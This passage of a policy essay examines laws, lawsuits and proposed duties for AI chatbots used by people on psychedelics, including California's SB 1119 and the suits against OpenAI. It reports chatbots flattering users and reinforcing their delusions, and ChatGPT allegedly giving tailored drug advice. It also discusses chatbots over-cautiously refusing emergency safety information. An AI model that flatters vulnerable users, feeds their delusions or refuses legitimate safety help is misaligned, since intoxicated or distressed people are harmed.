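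Even when these laws apply, they don't require much for someone who is tripping. New York and Washington define self-harm as intentional injury, so an operator has no duty to respond to a user who is overheating on MDMA or hasn't slept for four nights.

### California's stricter rules for children

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, is much more demanding. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings.

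Under SB 1119, the operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging drug use, flattering the child excessively, claiming to be conscious or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health worry. Chatbots did several of these things to the adults whose delusions Moore and colleagues studied, but these rules for children wouldn't have protected them.

When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law requires the operator either to notify a linked parent or to give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. The operator must also try to tell a parent if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. These requirements are weaker than some reports suggest. For example, Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes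 that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

SB 1119 deletes the children's section of SB 243, apparently from January 2027, but most of its own rules don't start until July. California may therefore go six months without a rule requiring break reminders for children. The first independent audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably applies to every app made specifically for use during psychedelic trips.

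The law could also affect adults by accident, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the children's protections, including the time limits. An adult alone at the peak of an LSD trip could then lose access to the chatbot after an hour.

New York may go further by keeping companion chatbots away from under-18s altogether. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that legislators passed a bill in June to do this, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill still needed the governor's signature.

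### Limits on AI therapy

Other states have restricted who can offer therapy. Illinois's 2025 law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, lets only licensed professionals provide it, which rules out a chatbot working alone. One of the law's stated aims is protection from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (levon003, 2025) notes that the law exempts peer support and religious counselling. The maker of a shaman persona might try to claim either exemption, though both seem meant for human helpers.

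Nevada bans AI systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, according to the statute quoted in NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*. Companies also can't claim that their AI can provide such care. Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) dates the law from July 2025, and Gigafact's *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $15,000.

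Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. The chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers face limits on advertising and on selling or sharing what users tell the chatbots. A supplier that tests its chatbot and files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence against some claims. Tennessee has a narrower rule. Since July 2026, AI systems there can't present themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

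Social workers in Nevada support their state's law because they want licensed people to deliver care. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The objection has some merit. Therabot reduced depression in a randomized trial, but the law's wording seems to ban it because its makers programmed it for therapy. ChatGPT has no comparable evidence, yet it remains available because it is sold as a general-purpose tool. People who can't get Therabot may well use ChatGPT instead.

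A trip-sitting app would probably fall outside all four laws if it offered only company and avoided the word "therapy", but it would face much greater legal risk if its maker promised that it could treat trauma with the help of mushrooms.

### Federal, European and British rules

The FDA also looks closely at what a product claims to do. Under its policy on general wellness products, updated in January 2026, it generally doesn't regulate low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle and don't claim to treat a disease. An app that claims to treat depression is likely to be a medical device, so its maker would need evidence that it works. When outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the FDA had not authorized any such product. A chatbot sold as company for a recreational drug trip may not count as a device, even though it could be riskier to use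 than many devices.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The inquiry collects information but doesn't impose rules. The commission can also sue over deceptive advertising, and an app that claimed without evidence to be a safe replacement for a sitter would be an obvious target.

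Congress might replace the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some covering chatbots, while several senators criticized a House-passed package as "toothless". President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

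The European Union's AI Act bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. The Act doesn't list intoxication, but its ban on manipulation might protect someone who is tripping. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The Act has no crisis protocol requirement like California's.

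Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, which leaves out some one-to-one chatbots. The government said in early 2026 that it would close this gap. In both Britain and the EU, a chatbot intended to treat an illness has to meet the rules for medical devices.

### What the lawsuits argue

Lawsuits could change chatbots sooner than any of these rules. The families suing OpenAI over deaths rely heavily on the claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. In California, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if the company was careful. A design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. Plaintiffs therefore focus on features such as memory and sycophancy, which are easier to describe as design choices than a single bad reply is.

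A second theory is failure to warn, which means that a company didn't tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about and that ordinary users wouldn't recognise. In Sam Nelson's case, OpenAI could point out that ChatGPT had warned him about mixing sedatives, and his parents could respond that nobody warned him about relying on ChatGPT. But a company can add a warning cheaply, so if families win only on this ground, the main result may be more small print.

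Nelson's parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, because ChatGPT allegedly tailored its drug advice to him. This theory could cause problems for harm-reduction services. A general leaflet on overdose is clearly not medical practice, but the more a chatbot takes account of a user's medicines and heart condition, the more useful its advice becomes and the more it resembles a doctor's.

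Causation is a problem for all of these claims, because a court has to decide whether the person would have died anyway. OpenAI also argues in the Raine case that the user misused ChatGPT. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

The best-known ruling came in a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. As of early December 2026, no suit over a death linked to ChatGPT seems to have reached a verdict.

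### Duties for each kind of product

Existing laws mostly sort chatbots by whether they act like a friend or claim to be a therapist. For people who are tripping, it would make more sense to base the rules on how the maker invites them to use the chatbot. A company that sells an app for use on mushrooms knows that its users will be intoxicated, so it should have to do more to protect them than the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

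The table proposes equivalents for the main safeguards of psychedelic care. No legislature has adopted this scheme, and nobody has tested it.

| Safeguard in psychedelic care | General-purpose chatbot | Persona built on one | App marketed for drug experiences | Clinical tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety review before a trial | Test for drug emergencies, mania and psychosis before each major release | Platform tests popular drug-related personas | Independent test with simulated trips, repeated after any change of model | Clinical trial and regulator's approval |
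| Screening | Ask about risks when drug use comes up | The same | Required before first use, with a clear "don't use this" | Clinician checks records |
| Monitor in the room | Direct route to a crisis line | The same, and no claim to be a sitter | Trained person on call, plus a named sober adult | Clinician responsible for the session |
| Staying until the drug wears off | Break reminders, except in an emergency | The same | No cut-off during a trip | Set by the treatment plan |
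| Session notes | Users can see and delete memories | No memory of its own | Safety facts only, deleted after aftercare | Medical record |
| Adverse event reporting | Published totals, open to outside researchers | Platform counts complaints | Report serious events to a regulator within days | Same rules as other medical devices |

A persona's author may be a hobbyist with no money for testing, so most of the duties should fall on the platform. The author can still be responsible for what they claim the persona can do. A platform can reasonably let someone publish a "gentle listener", but it should take down an "experienced trip sitter that keeps you safe".

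The most expensive duty is keeping a person on call. Covering all hours takes about five full-time staff. At $60,000 a year each, that comes to $300,000, which is $10 per session for an app with 30,000 sessions a year and $1,000 per session for one with 300. At Fireside Project's escalation rate of about 1 in 300, the larger app might expect about 100 emergencies a year, and one person on call could probably handle most of them. Companies with small apps could share a service or pay a helpline to provide cover. A company that still can't afford it shouldn't market its app for use during a trip.

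Session limits have the same drawback as break reminders, since they could help a manic user but cut off someone in the middle of a bad trip. A better rule would restrict what the chatbot does after long use. The chatbot could stop discussing what the user's visions mean but keep helping them stay safe until a person takes over.

SB 1119 is a useful model for rules on chatbot memory. It bans carrying memories between a child's conversations, except for information needed for the child's safety. If a chatbot does keep memories for older teenagers, the operator must have effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from using those memories to reinforce earlier conversations on risky topics. An app for adults could similarly record when the user took a dose and how long they slept, but not that the user is a prophet.

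Adverse event reports would be more useful than the referral counts California requires. Companies should report the deaths, hospital stays and psychotic episodes they learn about, along with the number of sessions, so that outsiders can estimate a rate. Companies often won't know what happened after a chat, so doctors and relatives need a way to report too. California's attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots by 2028. The wording doesn't limit the system to children, and an emergency doctor who sees a case like the one Shah and Morrin described could perhaps use it.

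### Fireside Project's Lucy

Some uses of AI in psychedelic support need far fewer rules. Fireside Project has built an AI, Lucy, for training rather than for answering its helpline. Lucy plays a person going through a difficult psychedelic experience so that trainees can practise giving support.

A trainee practising with Lucy, a simulated caller, is sober, knows that the distress is simulated and can stop at any time. If Lucy responds unrealistically, a trainer can correct the lesson before it affects a real caller. Trainees may become overconfident, for example if Lucy always calms down after a kind question. They also can't practise noticing that someone is dangerously hot. Sensible rules would require checking whether training with Lucy improves conversations with real callers, and getting callers' consent before using their recordings to build a simulator.

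### Privacy and the police

Most of the proposed safeguards require a company to know more about its users, many of whom are admitting to a crime. A record of someone's drug, dose and state of mind could help save their life, but a prosecutor, an employer or an ex-spouse in a custody dispute might also want it.

Under American law, prosecutors generally need a patient's consent or a special court order to use records from many addiction treatment programmes against the patient. An ordinary chat log has no such protection, and deleting it may not help. For several months in 2025, a court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

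Safety rules can add to the privacy risk. SB 1119 requires operators to keep relevant records for at least three years when its duties on serious self-harm apply. Bereaved parents have a strong interest in those records, since the suits against OpenAI depend on chat logs. However, an adult who had a frightening but harmless night on mushrooms has good reason to want the record deleted. The law should protect chats in apps marketed for drug experiences as it protects addiction treatment records, and those apps should store as much as possible on the user's phone.

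Requiring companies to send help raises a related problem. An earlier Virginia bill, which never became law, would have required operators to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases. The Future of Privacy Forum says this raised significant privacy and safety concerns. Oregon does not define "additional intervention", which could lead a nervous company to make similar reports, and most automatic alerts could be false alarms. It would be better for the law to require a clear offer of human help, and to leave the decision to call emergency services without the user's consent to trained people who have spoken to the user.

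### Who wants which rules

OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", Lecher reports. In *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), the lawyer Kandi Parsons explains that safeguards cost money and businesses generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. OpenAI had already built alerts for parents, so it loses little when others have to offer something similar. This makes its support weaker evidence that the law is strict enough.

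Harm-reduction workers worry more that cautious companies will block safety information. SB 1119 bars a chatbot from encouraging children to take drugs, but a company afraid of lawsuits may also have its chatbot refuse to help a 17-year-old who asks whether a friend on MDMA is overheating. The law could reduce that risk by protecting companies that give accurate emergency advice, much as many states protect people who call an ambulance for an overdose.

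Civil-liberties groups have similar concerns about access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed a social media law that Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119, partly because it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Age checks also make anonymous use harder, which matters to people asking about illegal drugs. Parsons expects some groups to bring free-speech challenges if states pass stricter AI laws.

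People who find commercial chatbots too restrictive or intrusive can download an open model and run it on their own computer. This leaves no log on a company's server, but nobody can make the model show a crisis line or connect the user to a person, and anyone with some technical skill can remove its safety training. Nobody seems to have measured how many people would switch. Fear of exposure is probably a stronger reason for a drug user to switch than an occasional suggestion to call a friend, so rules that require identity checks or long-term storage of chats are more likely to drive people away than rules that require such suggestions.
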